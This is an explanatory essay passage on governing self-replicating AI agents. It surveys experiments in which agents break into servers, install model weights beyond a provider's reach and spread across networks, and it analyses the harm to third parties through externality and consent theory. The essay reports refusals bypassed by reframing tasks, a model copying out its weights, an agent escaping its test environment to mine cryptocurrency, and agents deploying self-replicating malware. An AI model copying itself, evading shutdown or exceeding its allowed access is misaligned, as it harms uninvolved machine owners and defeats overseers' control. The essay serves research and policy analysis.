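# Governing self-replicating AI agents that affect people who never agreed to them

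## What self-replicating AI agents are and who counts as a third party

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, driven by a language model, that can set up working copies of itself on other computers, and each copy can do the same. Several research groups built such agents in 2025 and 2026 and tested them on machines they controlled. If one spread outside its developers' control, much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as the owner of a computer that ends up hosting a copy, or the patients of a hospital whose systems stop working. They may never learn who started the agent. Governing such agents is partly a technical problem, which depends on what they can do and who can stop them, and partly an economic and legal one.

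A language model does the agent's reasoning. It is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. One model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers send in text and get text back. The company running the model is then its provider, and it can cut off any customer. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it without permission and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

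A language model on its own only writes text. To act, it needs a harness (sometimes called scaffolding), which is ordinary software that shows the model a goal and a list of possible actions, reads its reply, carries out the command in it, and feeds the result back for the next step. The model and harness together make an agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built their test agents this way in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, using harnesses that could run commands on a computer and, in some versions, browse the web. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOCK* that a language model without tools cannot in practice replicate.

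*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an article from the AI company Anthropic, defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Worms are much older than language models, and most have contained no AI. They carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so they can no longer spread once owners install updates that close those holes. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead put an open-weight model inside a worm, which then worked out an attack for each machine it encountered. If one hole is closed, such a worm can look for another. An agent can also replicate without breaking in, for example by renting a server under a false name and installing itself there.

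### Three things called replication

The word "replication" covers a wide range of events. SOCK, a set of self-replication tests by Raizada and colleagues, uses a scale that starts at 0 with copying a file inside a folder. Level 2 is copying into a neighbouring virtual machine, level 3 is transfer to a remote machine, and level 4 is spread across a network. A separate scale covers persistence, for example whether a copy keeps running after the program that made it has ended. Copying a file inside a folder threatens nobody. The most important questions for people outside the system are what a copy needs to keep running and who controls those resources. On these questions, "replication" refers to three quite different things.

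An agent makes a full copy of itself by transferring its weights, harness and instructions to a new machine and starting the model there. The agents in Air and colleagues' study did this by breaking into a server, sending over the weights, installing the software needed to run the model, and checking that the new copy responded. In a minority of successful runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although nobody had suggested it. Either way, the copy runs the model on the machine it occupies and has no account for the model's provider to close, so it can keep running after the provider shuts the model down.

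Guan and colleagues extended this to machines too weak to run a model. In their worm, a copy on a weak device sends its queries to a copy on a stronger infected machine. The weak copy depends on that stolen hardware, and a defender would have to find every machine running the model.

The term "self-replication" can cover an agent that installs a different model from its own. When Air and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents had no access to their own weights, so the experimenters gave them an open-weight Qwen model to install instead. This substitution makes little difference to the owner of the server where the new model runs.

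Copying a persona requires moving far less data than copying weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, keeps the details specific to an agent, such as its instructions and personality, in a few text files of around 50 kilobytes, about two million times smaller than the weights in the example above. The harness is free to download, and the model usually runs on a provider's servers, so the agent can reproduce by uploading its text files to another server, installing the harness there and connecting to a model.

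In this case, the provider can stop a copy by closing its account. But it must first pick the agent's requests out of an enormous volume of ordinary traffic, much of which also comes from automated programs. The persona can also move to a rival's model or an open-weight one, where the same text files will run with more or less skill. If it moves to an open-weight model, no provider can shut it down. If only a few companies sell models good enough for long tasks, those companies can do a lot to stop a persona from spreading, but they can do less as open-weight models improve.

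Text can spread in this way without creating a new agent. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that passes between OpenClaw agents that people are already running, and reports tests of it with five different underlying models. Cutting off one of those models would not have protected agents running on the other four.

The word's remaining use is for the authorised spawning of helpers, which is harmless in itself. In one harness that Kinniment and colleagues built, the main agent could hand a task to a new subagent, which started with a clean memory and exchanged messages with the others. The number of agents goes up, but they all work inside one system with the deployer's permission. These helpers do not survive a shutdown by the provider or the deployer. Spawning can still be a step towards full replication, as when Air and colleagues' open-weight agents broke into a server and then started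 a helper whose only job was to install the full copy.

### From automata theory to rogue replication

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea of self-replicating machines its first rigorous form in the late 1940s, when he asked what a machine would need to build another as complicated as itself. His design combined a constructor that follows a written description, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs the two in turn and places the duplicate in the new machine. The description serves as both instructions to follow and text to copy. An agent that copies its weights and prompt to a new server and then runs them follows much the same pattern.

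Von Neumann's automata existed only on paper, but in November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-replicating worm onto the early internet. The worm destroyed no files, but it made many machines unusable by running too many copies of itself on them. Morris had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even if a machine already seemed to be running a copy, in case administrators faked an infection to keep it out, and that rate was far too high. By the usual rough estimate, the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The incident led to Morris's criminal conviction and the founding of CERT, the first computer emergency response team.

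The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement from a conference of researchers, called for strict controls on AI systems designed to replicate themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth. In 2023 the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, made this ability testable and named it "autonomous replication and adaptation". In its report, Kinniment and colleagues consider an agent capable of this to the extent that it can do four things without help: make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve its own weights and harness on new systems, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

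The definition deliberately excludes theft of the weights, so that the measure would still be informative if the weights leaked or someone stole them. The main concern was that a large population of copies would be hard to predict. Once thousands of copies run outside human control, possibly for years, they can spend money on making more copies or on building better software for themselves, and a test of the original agent no longer puts much of a limit on what the population might do. The agents of 2023 were far from capable of this and completed only the easiest of the study's twelve tasks.

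Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that Anthropic's later definition gave more weight to offensive skills, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. METR returned to the subject in 2024 with its account of "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarize as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), again divided the ability into four parts: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping that computing power while avoiding a return to human control.

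Earning money has since become less central. A worm that steals its computing power needs no income, and Guan and colleagues observe that each new infection then costs the attacker nothing extra. So an agent that cannot earn money could still spread, even though it falls well short of the 2023 definition.

### How a release comes about

Some releases would be deliberate. Air and colleagues expect criminals and state-aligned groups to have reasons to deploy self-replicating agents, such as spying and keeping access to systems that defenders are trying to clean. Deploying them might not take much effort. In one of their experiments, the researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on one machine, and the agent and its copies did the rest themselves.

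A release is accidental if someone means to keep an agent contained and fails. Guan and colleagues evidently thought this could happen with their own worm, because they ran it only inside an isolated virtual network, gave it no way to hide its tracks, and built in features to contain its spread. A hobbyist who builds a similar worm at home may take none of these precautions. The Morris worm doesn't fit this definition neatly, because its author released it on purpose but didn't intend the damage.

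An agent could also begin to replicate on its own initiative during some other task. The clearest reported incident of this kind of initiative involved no copying. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In practice, initiative is hard to distinguish from accident. If a deployer tells an agent to keep a service running whatever happens, and the agent copies itself onto a stranger's server, observers will disagree about whether to blame the agent or the instruction.

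Researchers distinguish an agent's capability to replicate (whether it can if it tries) from its propensity (whether it tries). When someone deliberately releases an agent to replicate, that person supplies the intention, so capability matters more than propensity. Many models still refuse. The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested refused in 77 of its first 124 runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model not to refuse. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only capability, so they replaced refusals with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan.

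To replicate on its own initiative, an agent needs both the ability and the propensity, and the evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. AISI suggested in 2025 that models may be held back more by lack of ability than by lack of motive, and pointed to experiments in which models tried to copy their weights out. The conditions in such experiments were often contrived. In one that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition, but only after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. The experimenters had given those models access to a cluster of machines, so the behaviour lies somewhere between spawning helpers and escaping.

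AISI later reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025. This is some reassurance about the models of that time, but it may not apply to newer ones. Developers are training agents to pursue longer-term goals with less supervision, and an agent with a long task generally does better if it keeps running.

### Who the third parties are

A third party is a person or organisation that is affected by an agent but has not dealt with its developer or deployer. Suppose a web designer uses an agent, running on an open-weight model, to look after a client's online shop, and tells it to keep the shop online no matter what. The hosting bill goes unpaid. The agent finds a dental practice's server, which has a powerful graphics processor for handling scans and a password that nobody ever changed, and copies itself there. To raise money for hosting, the copy emails false invoices to the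 patients, and a retired teacher pays one. Further copies search for new machines, which slows the local network so much that a pharmacy cannot take card payments for an afternoon.

One group of third parties is the owners of machines whose computing power the agent takes, such as the dental practice. The practice loses processing time and electricity, and it has to pay someone to clean the server. Which owners are exposed depends on the hardware a model needs. The open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested ran on expensive server-grade processors, which suggests that the exposed owners are businesses and universities. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months from replicating across cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Many people who own one hardly think of it as a computer.

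The teacher is one of the people harmed by what the copies do, even if no copy runs on a machine the teacher owns. Kinniment and colleagues list ransomware, blackmail, manipulation and paying humans to commit crimes among the things a large population of copies could do at scale. AISI says the effects could range from those of an especially malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Such harm depends on what the copies are trying to achieve, and it increases as they multiply.

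The pharmacy belongs to the group of everyone who relies on a network or service that degrades. Conventional worms have already shown how large this group can get. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service, so an attack on hospital computers also harmed patients. NotPetya, later that year, caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. People in this group may have the most trouble tracing what happened to them, because a patient whose appointment is cancelled may not be told why.

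One party can belong to several of these groups, and a victim can pass the harm on. The false invoices and the next break-in both come from the dental practice's server. Some third parties are also partly to blame. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either worm struck, and the practice could have changed its password. People whose OpenClaw agents catch a worm like the one in *AgentWorm* are borderline third parties. They took on some risk by choosing to run an agent with access to their files and accounts, but they had no dealings with whoever launched the worm.

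## How well current AI agents can copy themselves and spread

The number of third parties a release would reach depends on how often an agent succeeds in copying itself, how long each copy takes and what it costs. It also depends on whether one company can switch the copies off or defenders have to find them machine by machine. Experiments since 2025 have measured most of these factors. All the experiments made the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory, but by different amounts, so a higher success rate in one doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous agent.

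### Copying onto a machine within reach

The first high success rates came from tests in which the agent already had access to the machine where its copy would run. In 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems this way, and 11 copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for another of the Fudan systems, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in a simple harness. Because the researchers supplied the machine, the test did not cover how an agent would obtain one or how long it could keep it.

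Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion that year with RepliBench, a broader set of 86 tasks. They judged that none of the five leading models they tested yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, because a model that fails 93% of the time can still meet it. The tasks were also tested separately, whereas one failed step can end a real attempt. Still, AISI's measure of these skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, so a reassuring result from that period goes out of date quickly.

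### Adding the break-in

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade Research, published tests of the full sequence, from break-in to working copy. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a query. The Qwen agents installed their own weights, and the Claude and GPT agents installed the largest of the Qwen models. These are the results against the first target:

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
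|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
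| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline figures. This makes sense for open-weight models, since anyone planning a release can train the model not to refuse. Only the provider can retrain a closed model, so for Claude and GPT the last column is probably closer to what an outsider would achieve, though rewording the request gets around some refusals.

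Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the table probably understates what the best agents could do by late 2026. In this test, Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. The harder part was moving and starting the model, and most of the later improvement came there.

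The 81% figure is Opus 4.6's success rate at installing a Qwen model, not a rate of spread. That Qwen model has to make the next copy at its own, much lower success rate, unless it can also use a Claude account. Anthropic could stop the first agent by closing its account, but the Qwen copies already installed would keep running. The success rates of models that copied themselves are therefore the relevant figures for sustained spread without a provider.

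Success rates fell in later rounds. When the researchers had a copy of Qwen3.5-122B attack a different server in a second round, it produced a working copy in 9% of runs without a refusal. In the third round, that rate was 6%, and the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. The researchers started each of these rounds themselves. In a variant where the agent had to start the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

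Air and colleagues used a single prompt to start a chain in which Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, making three copies in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. One completed chain shows that the process can repeat and roughly how fast, but not how often it succeeds. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success and the agent got one try at each, about 4% of chains would produce all three copies.

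Copying typically took 30 to 60 minutes. The smaller Qwen models need one graphics processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and a third of attempts succeed, each working copy costs roughly $1.50 to $6 in computing. Once the copies run on stolen hardware, the attacker pays nothing for computing.

Since no provider can switch these copies off, defenders would have to find them. Cybersecurity experts who spoke to Live Science doubted that such an agent would get far unnoticed. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network should attract attention, and one of the experts, Watkins, considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate because of the hardware it needs. The hardware objection holds for the largest models but is much weaker for the Qwen models in these tests, which are far smaller.

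Whether anyone would notice the network traffic depends on whose servers are involved. Large transfers of model files are routine at organisations that run AI models, and those organisations own many of the servers with suitable hardware. The agents also moved the files in several ways, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intrusion, which is long enough for many copies at an hour each. But a typical intrusion doesn't involve sending 119 gigabytes to a new machine, and one that does might be detected much faster.

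The choice of targets is a bigger weakness. The researchers planted one easy flaw in each server, and the servers had none of the monitoring or other defences that a real company would normally have. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find servers that were reachable, poorly defended and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it. They also didn't tune the harness or retrain any model for the task, so a determined attacker might do better on the parts they did test.

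### A week on a company network

Guan and colleagues, a University of Toronto-led team, got around part of the hardware problem with the worm described earlier, which lets weak machines rely on stronger ones for reasoning. In June 2026 they reported 15 week-long runs on a simulated company network of 33 machines. The worm began each run as a single copy with no information about the network. On average it spread to 20.4 machines, or 62%, and took about five days to reach half the network. The longest chains of copies reached a seventh generation, in two of the runs.

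The worm gained full control of a machine in 44% of its attempts, but different copies kept retrying machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over, and one often eventually succeeded. Once in control, the worm installed itself 88% of the time. That rate depended heavily on special installation tools the researchers had written because the model made frequent mistakes when it tried to do the installation unaided. An attacker would have to do similar engineering first but would not need a better model, since the worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that runs on one graphics processor.

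Defenders would find it hard to cut off the worm's free computing power. If they switched off a machine running the model, the weaker copies would send their queries to another. Surviving copies could also reinfect cleaned machines. Partial removal might therefore achieve little, though this is inferred from the worm's design, because nobody tried to remove it during the experiment.

The 15 main runs did not fully test the claim that the worm supports itself on stolen hardware. The team had too few processors to give each simulated network its own, so all copies drew on a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. A real outbreak starting with a single suitable machine could run short of computing power, so Guan and colleagues accept that their spreading times may be too short.

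The network was also about as easy to spread through as a network can be. Every machine had at least one usable flaw and could contact every other machine, and no security software was running. Real companies have many badly maintained machines, but these usually sit among better-protected ones, so it would be a mistake to expect 62% of a real company's computers to be compromised in a week.

Two results should carry over better to real networks. First, the worm was slow. It needed hundreds of queries to the model for every target, so it took days to do what a conventional worm can do in minutes or hours, and alert defenders could use that time to respond. It also made no attempt to hide and left recognisable traces, although a criminal version presumably would hide. Second, the worm could exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training. With the help of published security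 notices, it took over three further machines with such flaws in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners who count on having a few weeks to install an update may have less time than that.

### Television boxes and borrowed models

Servers with powerful processors are still a small part of the internet. On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman published experiments on whether AI could spread across cheap household devices instead. They warn that small models may be months from doing so, based on several separate tests, none of which covered the whole process.

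In one test, the researchers split Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes to see whether such hardware could run a useful model at all. Each box costs about $55 and has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes.

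In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to install a model on unfamiliar hardware and got it running on eight of nine types of device. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. In a long outbreak, copies could therefore get better at spreading without anyone retraining the model.

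The test most like a worm used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were cut off from the rest of the internet. The agent had to find the machines, transfer its files and start a model on each. Of the open-weight models in the test, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. A Chinese account of the study, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that it reached seven in the fifth trial and that it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the machines.

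According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that GLM-5.2 itself stayed on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. They also acknowledge that the devices had an open connection that required no login, which makes their success rate an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

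Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued on social media that, given these concessions, the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He said the researchers had used their own software to start the models, instructed them to spread, and left the machines open on purpose. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in capability.

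Kurtzer is right that this was not strictly self-replication. A model on one server installed a weaker model elsewhere, but the weaker model did not direct the next round of copying, so switching off the first server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator of this kind could not be shut off from one central place, but their point applies to a future agent whose small models can direct the copying themselves.

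The complaint about explicit instructions is weaker, since anyone who releases a worm deliberately will give it the same instructions. The open devices remove a real obstacle, though perhaps not a large one for the cheapest hardware. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet controlled more than two million hijacked devices, many of them off-brand TV boxes, and it needed no language model to spread. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) also describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

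Zhou and Freeman calculated, 量子位 reports, that a network of Kimwolf's size, with two million boxes, could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model if each group of 15 boxes ran one copy. Their combined output would only match that of some 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor. At the rental prices in Air and colleagues' study, 40 H100s cost $100–160 an hour. Anyone could rent that much computing power, so the advantage of using the boxes is that no rental company can cut off access.

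Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, the small models will have matched it only at spreading between open devices, and they will still run only as fast as a TV box allows. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of queries for each target. If a group of boxes needed 300 queries of 1,000 tokens each, one attempt would take about nine days. Open devices should take fewer queries, but the forecast doubling time of days seems unlikely to hold against targets with any defenses.

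### When copies outpace removal

Success rates alone don't determine whether an agent spreads. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with a reproduction number, which for an agent is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. If it stays above 1 the outbreak tends to grow, and if it stays below 1 the outbreak dies out. In the simplest case, it is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds:

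R = attempts per copy × success rate

Whether an agent with a given success rate spreads or dies out can depend on how quickly defenders remove its copies. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy that makes four attempts before its removal has a reproduction number of 4 × 0.33 = 1.32, and the twenty-fifth generation would contain about 1,000 copies on average. If defenders remove each copy after two attempts, the reproduction number is 0.66, and one release produces an average of about two further copies in total before it dies out.

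The published success rates all come from easy targets and are too imprecise to show whether a real agent's reproduction number would be above or below 1. With 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval around the 33% success rate extends from about 22% to 47%, so four attempts per copy could mean a reproduction number anywhere from 0.9 to 1.9. Counting refusals as failures lowers the central estimate to 1.08. If an agent has to start each new round itself and succeeds only 6% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did, each copy must make more than 16 attempts for the number of copies to grow.

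Chance also matters while there are few copies. Even at a reproduction number of 1.32, about 45% of releases would die out if each copy made four independent attempts to replicate, because the first few copies might all fail to replicate. One harmless escape would therefore be poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

The experiments measured how fast copies appear when nobody removes them. Growth also depends on how fast defenders remove copies, which none of the experiments measured. If a copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of its attempts succeed, it produces a new copy every three hours on average, so defenders would have to remove the typical copy in less than three hours to stop the growth. If they took 10 days, the copy would have time for 240 attempts and about 80 successes. It would almost certainly run out of suitable servers first, so the number of such servers matters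 a great deal, and it hasn't been tested.

If a slow replicator on household devices doubled in number every three days and nothing limited it, one copy would become 1,024 after 30 days and about two million after 63, as many devices as Kimwolf had at its peak. To hold such a population steady, defenders would have to remove copies after an average of about 4.3 days. This is far more time than they would have with the server-based agent, but the copies would be on devices that hardly anyone monitors.

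Outbreaks don't keep doubling after their early stages, because the easy targets run out and copies waste effort on machines that are already infected or well protected. In the Toronto runs, the worm didn't grow exponentially even at the beginning. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly constant rate, then levelled off when only the difficult ones remained. A network of 33 machines may be too small to predict much about spread on the internet, but the result is a reason to treat the 30-day figure as an illustration rather than a forecast.

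### Outside the laboratory

All of these copies ran on machines that researchers controlled, so the experiments are not evidence that a self-replicating agent has spread in the wild. Agents have already used some of the component skills on real systems. Guan and colleagues point to a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an agent built on Claude did 80–90% of the work of attacking its targets. People still made decisions at four to six points in each campaign, whereas a worm has to operate without human help.

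In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing after a containment failure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding with a partner company. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They were also running without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Breaking into a system is only one part of replication, but an agent instructed to copy itself could have escaped through the same mistake.

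Some evidence suggests that agents may also use self-copying programs during other work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to move shared software to a different programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The behaviour seems to have come from this conflict rather than from an instruction to spread. It differs from a model spreading its own weights, because malware that an agent writes need not contain a copy of the agent. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real deployments, though that behaviour need not have involved any copying.

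## External harm and the absence of consent

When an agent copies itself onto a stranger's server, its deployer gets whatever the copy produces, and the stranger pays for the electricity and the cleanup. Economists call the stranger's loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. The total cost to society includes both the deployer's cost and the stranger's, so a deployer who counts only their own will run some agents that do more harm than good.

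The same AI agent can expose a customer to a risk accepted by contract and impose an external harm on a business that agreed to nothing. In the earlier example, the online shop's owner hired the web designer and could have refused the terms, or asked for a lower price because an AI agent would be running the site. The dental practice whose server the agent took over had no terms to refuse. A clause limiting the designer's liability might bind the owner, but it can't bind the practice, which never signed it.

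Price rises are also a separate matter. If thousands of agents honestly rent graphics processors, rental prices go up and a university laboratory has to pay more. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and usually don't count it as waste, because the processor owner gains what the laboratory loses, whereas no one gains what the pharmacy loses when copies clog its network.

### Pigou's charge and Coase's bargain

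The economist Arthur Pigou's classic answer, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), was to make the actor bear the external cost. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) lists the policies that economists drew from Pigou for a smoky factory: make the owner liable for the damage, tax the smoke by the amount of damage it does, or keep the factory away from homes. If each tonne of smoke does $5 of damage and the tax is $5 a tonne, the factory will emit a tonne only when that is worth more than $5 to it. To set the tax, the government has to know how much damage the smoke does, but it doesn't need to know anything about the factory's business.

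A tax like this suits a factory, which can respond by burning less coal. A deployer decides only whether to run the agent, and after release the harm depends on how far the copies spread. The tax would therefore have to be charged before release and based on the risk. But the experiments so far can't show whether a real agent's reproduction number would be above or below 1, so a reasonable estimate of the harm could range from the cost of cleaning one server to the cost of a worldwide outbreak. There is also no way to collect the tax from a deployer who hides.

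Coase argued that the parties could sometimes reach an efficient result by themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray into a neighbour's crops, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth but earn the rancher only $2. If the rancher has to pay for damage, he won't keep the third steer. If he owes nothing, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to remove it, and both come out ahead. The herd has two steers either way, and the law affects only who pays.

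Economists later named the general claim the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) defends a version in which resources end up in efficient use, whoever holds the rights at the start, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing. Coase did not set out to prove a theorem. Medema describes the costless bargain as a convenient fiction, and Coase spent roughly two-thirds of his own article on the real world, where bargaining is expensive.

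### Which of Coase's premises fail

Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, quote a list of the theorem's premises from the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the legal scholar Matthew Spitzer. The list includes two parties who know each other's circumstances perfectly, no transaction costs, courts that cost nothing to use, no wealth effects, and a willingness to strike any bargain that benefits both sides. Coase adds that the law must first settle who has which rights. This last condition mostly holds for replicating agents, since many countries already forbid people to use a computer without its owner's permission, but almost all the others fail.

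A deployer who wanted permission to release a self-replicating agent would need it from everyone whose machine the agent could reach, and any one of them could refuse or demand an enormous price. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) illustrates this holdout problem with a town that values a park at $10 million and needs land from 1,000 owners, who each value their plot at $8,000. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping for a share of the surplus, the purchase fails.

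A deployer and the people its agent affects also don't know each other in advance. Coase lists discovering whom one wishes to deal with as the first requirement of a transaction, and a deployer can't do this when the agent chooses its targets as it goes. Even with a complete list of owners, negotiating with all of them would take too long. The Kimwolf botnet had two million hijacked devices at its peak, and a ten-minute discussion with the owner of each would take about 170 years of full-time work.

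Many victims don't know that anything has happened. The owner of a cheap TV box may never notice a copy of the agent running on it, and a patient whose appointment disappears may blame the hospital. Such people can't name a price before the release or claim payment afterwards. If the deployer is anonymous, a court can't help them enforce a bargain either.

Wealth matters because the outcome of bargaining depends on what people can pay as well as what they want. The retired teacher who paid a false invoice might badly want protection from such agents and still be unable to outbid a criminal group.

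Finally, bargaining breaks down if the victims have to pay the deployer to hold back, because each would prefer to let the others pay. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment from the farmer, and treated this as a manoeuvre on the way to an agreement. But a rancher has to buy the extra cattle, whereas anyone with an open-weight model can threaten to release a self-replicating agent at almost no cost. Most people would call this extortion, and paying one person leaves all the others free to make the same threat.

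This is all consistent with Coase, who called the assumption of costless transactions very unrealistic. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to help when a harm affects many people, as smoke does, but warned that regulation can cost more than the harm it prevents.

Coase's other main point, that harm is reciprocal, still applies to replicating agents. Restricting them harms the people who want to run them, and victims can sometimes avoid the damage more easily than anyone else, as the dental practice could have done by changing its password. Medema and Zerbe describe a related problem with compensation. If the damage depends partly on what the victim does, full payment removes the victim's reason to limit it. This is a fair objection to paying careless server owners in full. It is much weaker for people who don't know they are at risk, since they wouldn't have taken precautions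 anyway.

### Consent is a separate question

Even a complete account of an agent's harms and benefits would not show whether the people affected had agreed. If a copy of an agent enters an idle server, closes a security hole and deletes itself, the owner is better off but never gave permission. Conversely, a researcher who lets a worm wreck a laboratory machine has consented to the loss.

Actual consent is permission that a person has given, in words or by conduct, with some understanding of what it covers. Someone who leaves a device open to the internet has not consented to a stranger's agent, just as someone who leaves a door unlocked has not invited anyone in. Consent can also cover only part of what an agent does. A customer who lets an agent tidy files has not agreed to host copies of it.

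Hypothetical consent is a claim about what people would say if someone asked them. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, who can't answer and might die while they wait. It is a weaker justification when asking is possible but inconvenient. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, because people aren't bound by what they would have agreed to. At most, hypothetical consent is evidence that the act is in their interest. A deployer also has little basis for guessing what owners would say, since one would welcome an automatic repair while another runs a hospital machine that must not restart during an operation.

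Collective consent comes from a group's accepted procedure, such as a vote or an act of parliament, and it can bind members who disagree. This avoids the holdout problem, but somebody has to decide which group's consent counts. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues started in Canada reached the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. A Canadian law could have authorised at most the copying that took place in Canada.

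### Nozick on risk and compensation

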